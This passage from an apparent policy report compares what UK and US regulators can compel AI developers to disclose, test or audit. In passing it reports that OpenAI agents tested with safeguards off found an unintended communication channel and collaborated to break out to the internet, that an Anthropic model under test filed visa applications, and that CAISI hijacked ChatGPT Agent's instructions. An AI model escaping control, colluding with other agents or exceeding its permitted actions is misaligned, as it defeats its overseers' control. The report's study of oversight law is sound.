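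The ICO issued 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted or partly accepted every recommendation, which is a good result for voluntary audits. However, "partly accepted" could mean anything from a small compromise to a refusal of the main point. The companies with the worst practices had the most reason to decline an audit.

An auditor could find most of these faults without model weights. A filter is visible on the recruiter's screen, and a company's records should show whether it ever tested for accuracy. Guessing gender from names also matters in the hypothetical hiring case, because a vendor that used those guesses to compare men's and women's selection rates could easily miscalculate the gap.

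If the rejected applicant in that case complained in the UK, the ICO could demand records from both the vendor and the employer, but it would mainly examine whether they had handled her data fairly and lawfully. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces discrimination law, can investigate an employer it suspects of discriminating and require the employer to produce documents.

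### How Ofcom can order a test

The *Online Safety Act 2023* covers social networks and other services where users share content, as well as search engines and pornography sites. Ofcom can demand information from these services or from anyone else who appears to have it. It can also require them to "obtain or generate" information, so it can order a company to run a new test.

Suppose a social network has a built-in image generator that may undress people in photographs. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) explains how a test would normally work:

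1. Ofcom sends the company a draft notice so that it can comment on the technical details.
2. The final notice sets out the test. If the company has to assemble the test data, the notice specifies what they must contain.
3. The company's employees run the test, preferably on a separate test server so that ordinary users notice nothing.
4. The company sends Ofcom the results, usually as totals or percentages.

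Ofcom can also watch the test remotely if it gives at least seven days' notice. It reserves this power for serious or complex cases and expects that screen sharing on a video call will usually be enough. Officials cannot operate or change the system.

Ofcom has a clearer right to new test results than national authorities have under the EU AI Act. Its access is much shallower than the employee-level access to general-purpose models that the European Commission can demand. The draft notice also gives the company time to prepare. If it listed the prompts, engineers could block them within the week and leave similar ones working. Ofcom could check for this by trying other prompts from an ordinary account.

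Ofcom can use remote viewing even if a company has no UK premises. In audits and inspections without a warrant, it can watch systems only on equipment at UK premises. Remote viewing is therefore more useful against a chatbot company based in California, although Ofcom may find it harder to enforce a penalty there.

During an investigation, Ofcom can also require current and former employees to attend interviews. UK law protects interviewees from having their answers used against them in most criminal cases. The European Commission has no express power to require employees of general-purpose model makers to attend interviews.

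### What happens if a company refuses Ofcom?

Ofcom can fine a service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of £20 billion could face a fine of £2 billion, more than three times the EU AI Act's 3% maximum for a company of that size.

A service that ignores an information notice from Ofcom can also face a criminal fine. An individual who knowingly gives false information in reply, or destroys documents to keep them from Ofcom, can go to prison for up to two years. Lying in an interview is also a crime but, oddly, carries only a fine.

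Ofcom can also make a company name a senior manager responsible for its answer. That manager commits an offence if the company breaks the rules on information notices and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

The offences of ignoring an information notice or giving a misleading response apply only to the regulated service. If a social network used another company's image model, Ofcom could send that company a notice too, but the company would not commit one of these offences by ignoring it. Ofcom would have to rely on civil enforcement.

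### Experts at the company's expense

Ofcom can appoint a "skilled person" to report on a service, or require the service to appoint one whom Ofcom has nominated or approved. Either way, the service pays the skilled person directly. The service's employees, former employees and relevant contractors, as well as other providers of internet services, must help with the report. Those other providers could include the outside developer of an image model.

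The FCA has a similar power over banks and other financial firms under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. For instance, it could order a review of a bank's credit-scoring system to find out why the system rejects some groups of borrowers more often than others. The bank's suppliers must help the reviewer, so a software vendor that the FCA doesn't regulate might have to explain how its model works.

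| Power | When the regulator can use it | Who pays | What refusal can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO: approved person's report | To check compliance with data protection law | The company | A fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
| Ofcom: skilled person's report | To examine a possible breach, or a service that may be at risk of one | The service | A fine of up to £18 million or 10% of revenue |
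| FCA: skilled person's review | To examine any matter on which it could demand information | The financial firm | Proceedings for contempt of court, or an FCA fine with no fixed limit |

All three reports go to the regulator. The law restricts what the regulator may disclose, so the applicants, users or borrowers affected will often never see the reports. The recruitment audits were more open because the ICO published its overall findings.

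### The Grok investigations

Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 over the use of Grok to undress people in photographs. Ofcom set out to establish, among other things, whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images before changing its service and whether it had removed them quickly. The European Commission is also investigating this use of Grok.

X is a social network, so the Online Safety Act clearly covers it. Standalone chatbots do not fit neatly into the Act, as Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) explains. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, a chatbot falls outside the Act if it meets three conditions:

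- users can interact only with the chatbot, not with each other
- it does not search multiple websites or databases to write its answers
- it does not generate pornographic content

The Act could therefore cover a model when it answers on X but not when it answers in a separate app. A chatbot that produces pornography falls within the Act, but the main duty that follows is to keep children away from the material, which does little for an adult whose photograph someone has altered. Ofcom acknowledged that it lacked sufficient powers to act against Grok's "nudification tool", according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*.

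On 3 February, the ICO opened its own investigations into X and Grok's developer, xAI. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whether someone alters it on a social network or in a private chat, so the ICO could investigate the developer directly.

The government promised on 16 February to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services it does not yet cover. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explains that the new duties could cover illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit certain serious offences. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes that the Act also makes it a crime to develop or supply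 chatbots that generate certain prohibited content.

According to Rough, ministers had not used the power to extend the Online Safety Act by mid-October, eight months after the government promised to move quickly.

### The AI Security Institute tests by agreement

The AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has the UK's deepest expertise in testing frontier models. It tests models for dangerous abilities before and after their release. But it is not a regulator and has no legal power to demand a model, enter an office or fine a developer that refuses access.

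The AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025, but neither is legally binding. A developer can therefore decide which version of a model to share and how long the institute can test it.

Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release or the disclosure of incidents, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out. It also does not oblige a developer to act if the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than the developer does. The committee of MPs lists ten gaps in UK law, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims.

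The escape of OpenAI's agents in July had already raised the issue. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs another Commons committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what reporting requirements existed for such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The business committee said in November that the UK had no mandatory incident reporting.

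A right to demand access to models would be hard to enforce, since most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. It might also make some of them less willing to share more than the law required. But Parliament has imposed duties on foreign social networks with users in the UK, and it could do the same for foreign AI developers. The institute could keep its informal relationships with developers and use a legal power only when they refused access.

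### Do existing regulators cover enough?

Ministers argue that UK regulators can already examine AI without a general AI law. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness told MPs that legal responsibility is the same whether a decision comes from AI or from a simpler statistical method. An employer, for example, cannot escape discrimination law by blaming its software. In the government's view, specialist regulators already understand their sectors, and the AI Security Institute adds technical knowledge of the models. The government's response to a parliamentary inquiry on 20 November again emphasised the role of these regulators.

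The recruitment audits are good evidence for this view. The ICO began them in 2023 under existing law, while the EU's detailed requirements for hiring software will not apply until December 2027. Technology companies like the approach too. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* quotes a witness from Meta who called it "a really thoughtful and sensible approach". But Meta would have to comply with any stricter law, so its approval is weak evidence that the present rules protect the public.

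The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said he will not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argues that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), John Buyers of the law firm CMS says this overstates the law, which rights holders generally enforce by suing. Even if Narayan were right, copyright law would not help a regulator inspect a model trained abroad and sold in the UK.

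Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights rejects the government's position. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the law "patchy and confused" and notes that no single body coordinates AI regulation. The committee also objects that large developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to find or prevent a fault. It wants an AI bill and a new regulator.

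More powers would achieve little without more funding. Computer Weekly reports that the EHRC's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the committee was equivalent to a 35% cut. By that estimate, the EHRC would need about £26 million a year to regain its earlier spending power. A new AI regulator would also have to compete with developers and the AI Security Institute for the same engineers.

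UK regulators are much better placed to examine the hiring case than the hidden hacking test. Several of them can investigate biased hiring software, and between them they can get records, question staff and commission a technical report. If the former employee in the other invented case went to the UK authorities, the ICO would have little reason to demand a report on breaking into company networks unless personal data were involved. Ofcom could act only if the model were part of a service it regulates, and even then hacking ability would probably fall outside its remit. The AI Security Institute could repeat the test if the developer agreed to provide the model, but it could not make the developer hand over the original results.

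The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, could be used to add requirements, but Burnham accepts that it does not fully address the challenges of AI. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the business committee's inquiry, which is examining the bill and opened with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explaining why they had left over safety concerns. It also lists weak protection for whistleblowers as one of ten gaps, so a former employee would take a personal risk by reporting a test that no UK regulator clearly has the power to investigate.

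## What can the US federal government compel, and what depends on consent?

The US federal government can force an AI developer to hand over documents and its executives to testify, but only if the matter falls under a law that an agency already enforces. It has no general power to test a model before release or to make a developer hire an auditor, so both depend on agreements that companies can leave.

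Among federal agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, uses compulsion most visibly. In October 2026 it demanded records from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What the FTC can demand

The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The Act does not mention AI, but a false claim about a chatbot's safety can violate it, as can a false claim about any other product.

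| Tool | What it can obtain | What it must relate to | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil investigative demand | Documents, objects, written answers and testimony under oath | A possible breach of a law the FTC enforces | The FTC asks a court for an order; disobeying the order is contempt |
| Special report under Section 6(b) | Written reports and answers | A company's business, conduct, practices or management, without any suspected breach | A small daily penalty, or a court order |

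The FTC can send a civil investigative demand to anyone who may hold relevant evidence, including former employees, outside evaluators and cloud companies. The FTC must state what conduct it is investigating and which law may apply, but it does not have to show that anyone probably broke that law.

The Act defines documents to include electronic files and data in any medium, which on its face covers training data, source code and model weights. A developer would dispute, however, whether its weights reveal anything about what it told customers. The Act does not expressly let the FTC order a new test, as Ofcom can, or use a model with the same access as the developer's staff, as the European Commission can. FTC officials also cannot search a company's offices for a missing file.

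A company that objects to a demand normally has 20 days to ask the FTC to narrow or cancel it. If the FTC refuses and the company still does not comply, the FTC must ask a federal district court to enforce the demand. The judge considers whether the investigation is within the agency's authority, whether the demand is specific enough and whether the information is reasonably relevant. The Supreme Court set out this test in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about reports the FTC had demanded from salt producers, and agencies usually pass it.

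A company therefore risks no fine by refusing at first, and it can delay for months by fighting in court. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a model provider for ignoring a request. In the United States, however, anyone who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years.

The FTC mostly uses special reports under Section 6(b) to study an industry. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their AI investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it asked seven companies how they test and monitor companion chatbots, particularly for harm to children. The penalty for not answering is only a few hundred dollars a day, starting 30 days after a notice of default, which is far less than the daily payments the EU's AI Office can demand in a case about a chatbot. Section 6(b) demands have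 force because a court could order the company to comply.

### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began its investigation in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry became public on 30 September, amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents, as Walker reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026).

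On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations.

On 26 October, the day Anthropic pitched its share offering to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) also reports that people at other AI companies had received such demands, though the FTC did not name them. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

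The mix of documents suggests how the FTC might turn a safety incident into a consumer protection case. When an unreleased model breaks into another party's website, the victim is usually not the developer's customer, and the incident alone may not show that the developer deceived anyone. But if the developer was advertising its careful testing at the time, the incident report becomes evidence that the advertisement was false. The FTC would have more difficulty making this case against a developer that had made no specific claims about its testing.

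The inquiry also shows how much depends on an agency's choice of whom to investigate. Anthropic had told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and it is the only company the FTC has confirmed by name as facing demands for testimony. That does not prove bias, since Anthropic had disclosed several of its own incidents. But Brundage and colleagues' concern about politically motivated investigations applies to the FTC, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the president's AI task force.

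### The reporting duty that lasted less than 15 months

Developers briefly had a federal duty to report safety tests. President Biden imposed it on 30 October 2023 through Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence.

The order applied to companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They had to tell the Commerce Department about:

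- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from theft
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them
- the results of adversarial tests, including tests of whether a model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and power.

The Defense Production Act gives the government stronger investigative powers than the FTC Act does. The government can issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony and inspect premises, and a person who wilfully refuses can go to prison for up to a year. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make AI developers' reporting quarterly, but never completed it. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement on 20 January 2025.

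Critics had argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for the military, not to supervise the safety of commercial software. No court had settled the question before the revocation. A later president could try the same approach as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act, but a duty that rests on an executive order can be revoked by the next president.

### Testing by agreement

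The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, is the American counterpart of the UK's AI Security Institute. It tests frontier models but is not a regulator. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

In September 2025 OpenAI reported that these tests had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent's instructions, and the attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This kind of help gives developers a reason to cooperate, but CAISI cannot compel them to provide access to their models.

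CAISI does not need the developer's consent to test a model whose weights anyone can download, and in 2025 it examined models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The government can therefore study some foreign models in more depth than an American model whose developer refuses access.

A mid-2026 executive order created a voluntary 30-day review window in which developers can give national security agencies early access to the frontier models with the strongest hacking abilities, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). That is longer than the week or so that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, so if an agency found a dangerous ability and asked the developer to wait, the developer could still release the model.

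### What the White House Accord promises

President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Later White House statements name SpaceX, which owns xAI.

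The two-page text sets out four layers of control, as Mascellino describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
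3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the president's task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, gives two. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the audit itself has no deadline. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December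 and receive the first report in 2028 without missing either deadline.

The Accord specifies what the auditor should assess but, in Mascellino's account, guarantees no particular access. A company could show its auditor the written procedures and withhold access to the model, or it could provide much more. Anthropic mentions its Accord pledge when announcing METR's employee-like access, and it holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess. Another signatory could hire a firm on much weaker terms and still say that it had an external auditor.

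The auditor's findings go to the board committee. Mascellino mentions no duty to publish them or send them to the government, and the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company would therefore break no federal law merely by withdrawing, though it would probably annoy an administration that has other ways to put pressure on it.

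Audit firms have noticed how little the Accord requires of them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. An auditor writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them with poor work. Both sell audits and might gain from rules that keep rivals out, but they are right about the incentive. A company with four weeks to hire an auditor, and no required depth of audit, has little reason to choose the most demanding bidder. Bills that would license auditors are one possible answer.

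### An order to report incidents?

Trump's AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", has also made a demand that sounds compulsory. Its first action came after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately, according to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that Trump chose the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman to lead the task force.

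The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", as quoted in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). But participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first official meeting, on 15 October.

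A presidential task force cannot, on its own, require private companies to report incidents. That would take an act of Congress or an agency with suitable powers. The FTC could investigate a company that did not disclose an incident, but it would still have to connect the nondisclosure to an unfair or deceptive practice. A warning from the task force may still work, because companies that want government contracts and friendly regulators have good reason to report.

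### Can the FTC enforce a voluntary promise?

A voluntary promise can become legally enforceable once a company makes it publicly, because falsely claiming to keep it may be deceptive. The FTC has used this argument for years in privacy cases. Until 2015, American companies could join Safe Harbor, a voluntary scheme for handling Europeans' personal data. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to belong, including some that had let their membership lapse but left the claim on their websites.

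By the same reasoning, the FTC could act against an Accord signatory that told customers an independent auditor was checking its controls when it had hired nobody. That reasoning is much less useful against a shallow audit. If the auditor had seen only written procedures, the company could reply that its statement was literally true, and the FTC would have to prove that reasonable customers understood it to mean a real examination.

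Some of the promises are almost impossible to break. A company that says it "will aim" to convene a committee by a certain date can miss the date without having lied, unless it never intended to try. Each company also sets its own minimum standards for controls, so it can set them low and meet them.

The company could also argue that it made its promise to the president rather than to consumers, and that nobody chooses a chatbot because its developer has a board committee. The argument is weaker if the company repeats the promise in its marketing. And a business that gives an AI agent access to its network may care a great deal about whether anyone has checked the controls.

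Even in a clear case, the FTC usually has to obtain an order against a company for a first deceptive practice before it can seek fines. It can then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the resulting order required outside assessments every two years for 20 years. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the order. An Accord signatory caught lying could similarly be ordered to undergo audits, which the Accord does not require.

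The simplest way for a company to escape its commitments under the Accord is to withdraw openly. Once it has told its customers that it no longer follows the Accord, the FTC can challenge only the company's earlier claims. Under the FTC Act, the agency can therefore punish a company for lying about an audit, but it cannot make a company that has left the Accord hire an auditor.

### The hidden hacking test

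In the hypothetical case, the former employee knows that the developer left a hacking test out of its system card. The FTC would be the best federal agency to report this to.

The FTC could demand the test reports, earlier drafts of the system card and the messages in which staff discussed what to leave out. It could question the people who ran the test under oath. It could demand the records before knowing whether the card was misleading, as long as they were relevant to finding out. If the developer resisted, the FTC would have to wait for a court to enforce its demands, but anyone who deleted the report in the meantime would risk prison.

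The FTC would find it harder to win the case than to get the documents. If the card had stated that the model performed poorly at hacking, the FTC could show a false claim. Leaving out the model's hacking skill is easier to defend, because the developer could say that customers buy the model to write emails and that its hacking skill did not affect their choice. The FTC would probably focus on business customers, and on any general statement in the card that the developer had tested the model thoroughly and found no serious risks.

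The FTC would also struggle to repeat the test. CAISI has the expertise, but it would need the developer to provide the version without safety training. The 30-day review would help only if the developer had chosen to use it before release. The task force's reporting system may not cover the matter, since the former employee describes an ability the developer deliberately measured, not a model escaping control. Under the 2023 executive order, a developer whose model exceeded the computing threshold would have had to report the result without being asked.

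Suppose the developer had signed the Accord and its auditor found the hidden test. The auditor would tell the board committee, which could correct the system card or do nothing. But the FTC could demand the auditor's written report from either the developer or the auditor, so a voluntary audit is more valuable to the government than it appears from the Accord's terms. A developer worried about such a demand would also have a reason to limit what its auditor sees, or to have its lawyers commission the report and claim that it is confidential legal advice.

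## What must developers give to California, New York and other US states?

California and New York make the largest AI developers publish safety documents and send officials confidential reports. But neither state's frontier AI law lets officials test a model, read the passages a developer has redacted or enter its offices. For that kind of evidence, the states depend mainly on their attorneys general, who can subpoena an AI developer as they can any other business.

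California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with less computing power falls outside both laws, however capable it is. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, whose corporate groups have annual revenue of over $500 million.

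### What the public can read

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased model weights and uses outside evaluators. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

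Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Smaller developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, so a report could truthfully say that none took part. A system card containing all the required information counts as a transparency report.

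Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The laws' wording is very close, though New York requires the framework to explain the developer's methods "in detail".

In both states, a developer may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Neither law expressly allows officials to ask for it.

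New York nearly gave state officials a right to see developers' safety protocols. The bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 gave the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to a developer's protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the whole text with one modelled on California's and removed the right of access.

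### What officials receive in confidence

Large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run more advanced models internally than those they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The California and New York laws expressly cover these internal models, though officials see only the developer's summary. Lawyers still dispute whether the EU AI Act covers such models before release.

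A California developer can switch to another reasonable reporting schedule by telling the state. In New York, the office that receives the summaries must agree to the change.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
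| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Highest penalty in a suit by the attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First public summary of incidents | Due from 1 January 2027 | Due from 1 January 2028 |

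A developer that tells the police about an emergency must still report it to DIGIT within 72 hours, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalties in the table apply only to large developers.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of model weights or loss of control of a model if either injures or kills someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

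The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may not have met that definition. Narayan writes that most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI was testing for hacking ability with its safeguards turned off. They found an unintended way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. Unless the damage passed $1 billion or somebody was hurt, only the category for deception could apply. OpenAI could argue that its agents had exploited a technical flaw without deceiving anyone, in which case the 15-day deadline would never have started.

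### What New York's office can add

DIGIT has more power than California's Office of Emergency Services. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement must name the developer's main owners and contacts and "contain all the information required by the office". Developers also pay for DIGIT's work. After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information. The requirement amounts to registration rather than licensing, because nothing in the text lets DIGIT reject a developer whose model looks dangerous.

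DIGIT can also make rules to implement the Act and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements", such as information after a critical safety incident and "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". A rule could probably require developers to submit the unredacted framework, because the right to redact applies to documents a developer publishes, and a confidential filing is not a publication. The clause is much harder to read as a power to test models or enter premises, because neither is a reporting requirement.

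California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only to accept equivalent federal incident reporting in place of its own. It must review the incident reports it receives and can share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The law doesn't expressly let it share the summaries about internal use, even with the attorney general, who enforces the law. New York's office may share both the reports and the summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Narayan proposes that states share such reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

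### What a subpoena adds

California's Government Code lets the attorney general inspect and copy records, put written questions to a company, and subpoena documents, objects and witnesses. New York's attorney general can subpoena documents and testimony when investigating repeated fraud or illegality in business.

Courts enforce these subpoenas much as they enforce the FTC's demands, so a company that refuses to comply risks little until a judge orders it to. In New York, the judge may also make the company pay up to $50 in costs.

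An attorney general can subpoena the passages a developer redacted from a published document, which should still exist because of the five-year retention rule. The rule covers only those passages, and neither frontier law requires developers to keep raw test logs, early drafts or old versions of a model. Like an FTC demand, a subpoena might require a developer to hand over model weights but would not require it to run a new test.

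A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives the state's attorney general a subpoena power specific to AI. In response to a complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, along with performance measures and known limitations. This description resembles a short version of the EU's technical file, but the company does not have to write it until the attorney general asks.

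In the invented case of the hidden hacking test, California's attorney general would have an easier task than the FTC, which must show that the omission mattered to customers. If the developer tested the model under its framework, California law required it to publish the results. If the developer replied that its engineers ran the test informally, the attorney general could argue that the system card made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which is also illegal unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But the $1 million penalty is small for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, which takes in that much in about 26 minutes.

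California also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger or a breach of the law, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. Former employees are less clearly covered, since the text refers to an "employee". The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, as Davis Polk notes, but New York's general labour law protects former employees who report dangers to public safety.

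### Enforcement so far

No public lawsuit appears to have been filed under California's frontier law by early December 2026, and neither California nor New York has to publish incident figures before 2027. The best-known accusation came in February from a campaign group, The Midas Project, which said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. The dispute shows the weakness of a law that holds companies to rules they write themselves, because companies can write vague rules that are hard to break.

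New York is still hiring for DIGIT, its AI oversight office, which got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and give technical help to her other investigators.

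Some legislators consider the RAISE Act too weak. A bill introduced in late October would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate developers' safety practices. It would also let DIGIT limit the computing power used for training and let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) adds that the bill would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years. This would include well-funded companies with no product to sell, which the current revenue test misses. Illinois has already passed an audit law, and in September California created a system for certifying independent reviewers, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

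### Colorado and decisions about people

The frontier laws would not help the rejected job applicant in the invented hiring case, because a biased shortlist is not a catastrophic risk. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 addressed her situation by covering AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It required developers to document their training data, known limitations and steps against discrimination, and required employers and other deployers to assess the impact of their systems.

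The Act would have let the attorney general demand this material from developers and deployers without first suspecting a breach or going to court. Companies would have had 90 days to supply it. They could have marked trade secrets, and handing over a document would not have waived legal privilege. Like the EU's documentation duty, this would have created a file before anyone complained, but it would not have extended to the data or the model.

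Colorado never applied the Act in that form. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and in May they replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the compulsory impact assessments. It mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system influences a decision, explain unfavourable results and offer human review. Developers must still give deployers technical information, and companies must keep compliance records for three years. The attorney general can seek those records using ordinary consumer protection powers, but they may contain less about whether a vendor compared results for men and women.

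In July 2025 Massachusetts's attorney general used existing consumer protection and lending laws to obtain a $2.5 million settlement from the student lender Earnest, after alleging that it had failed to test its automated lending model for discrimination. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools, but most American applicants depend on an official or a lawyer taking up their case.

### The federal effort to displace state laws

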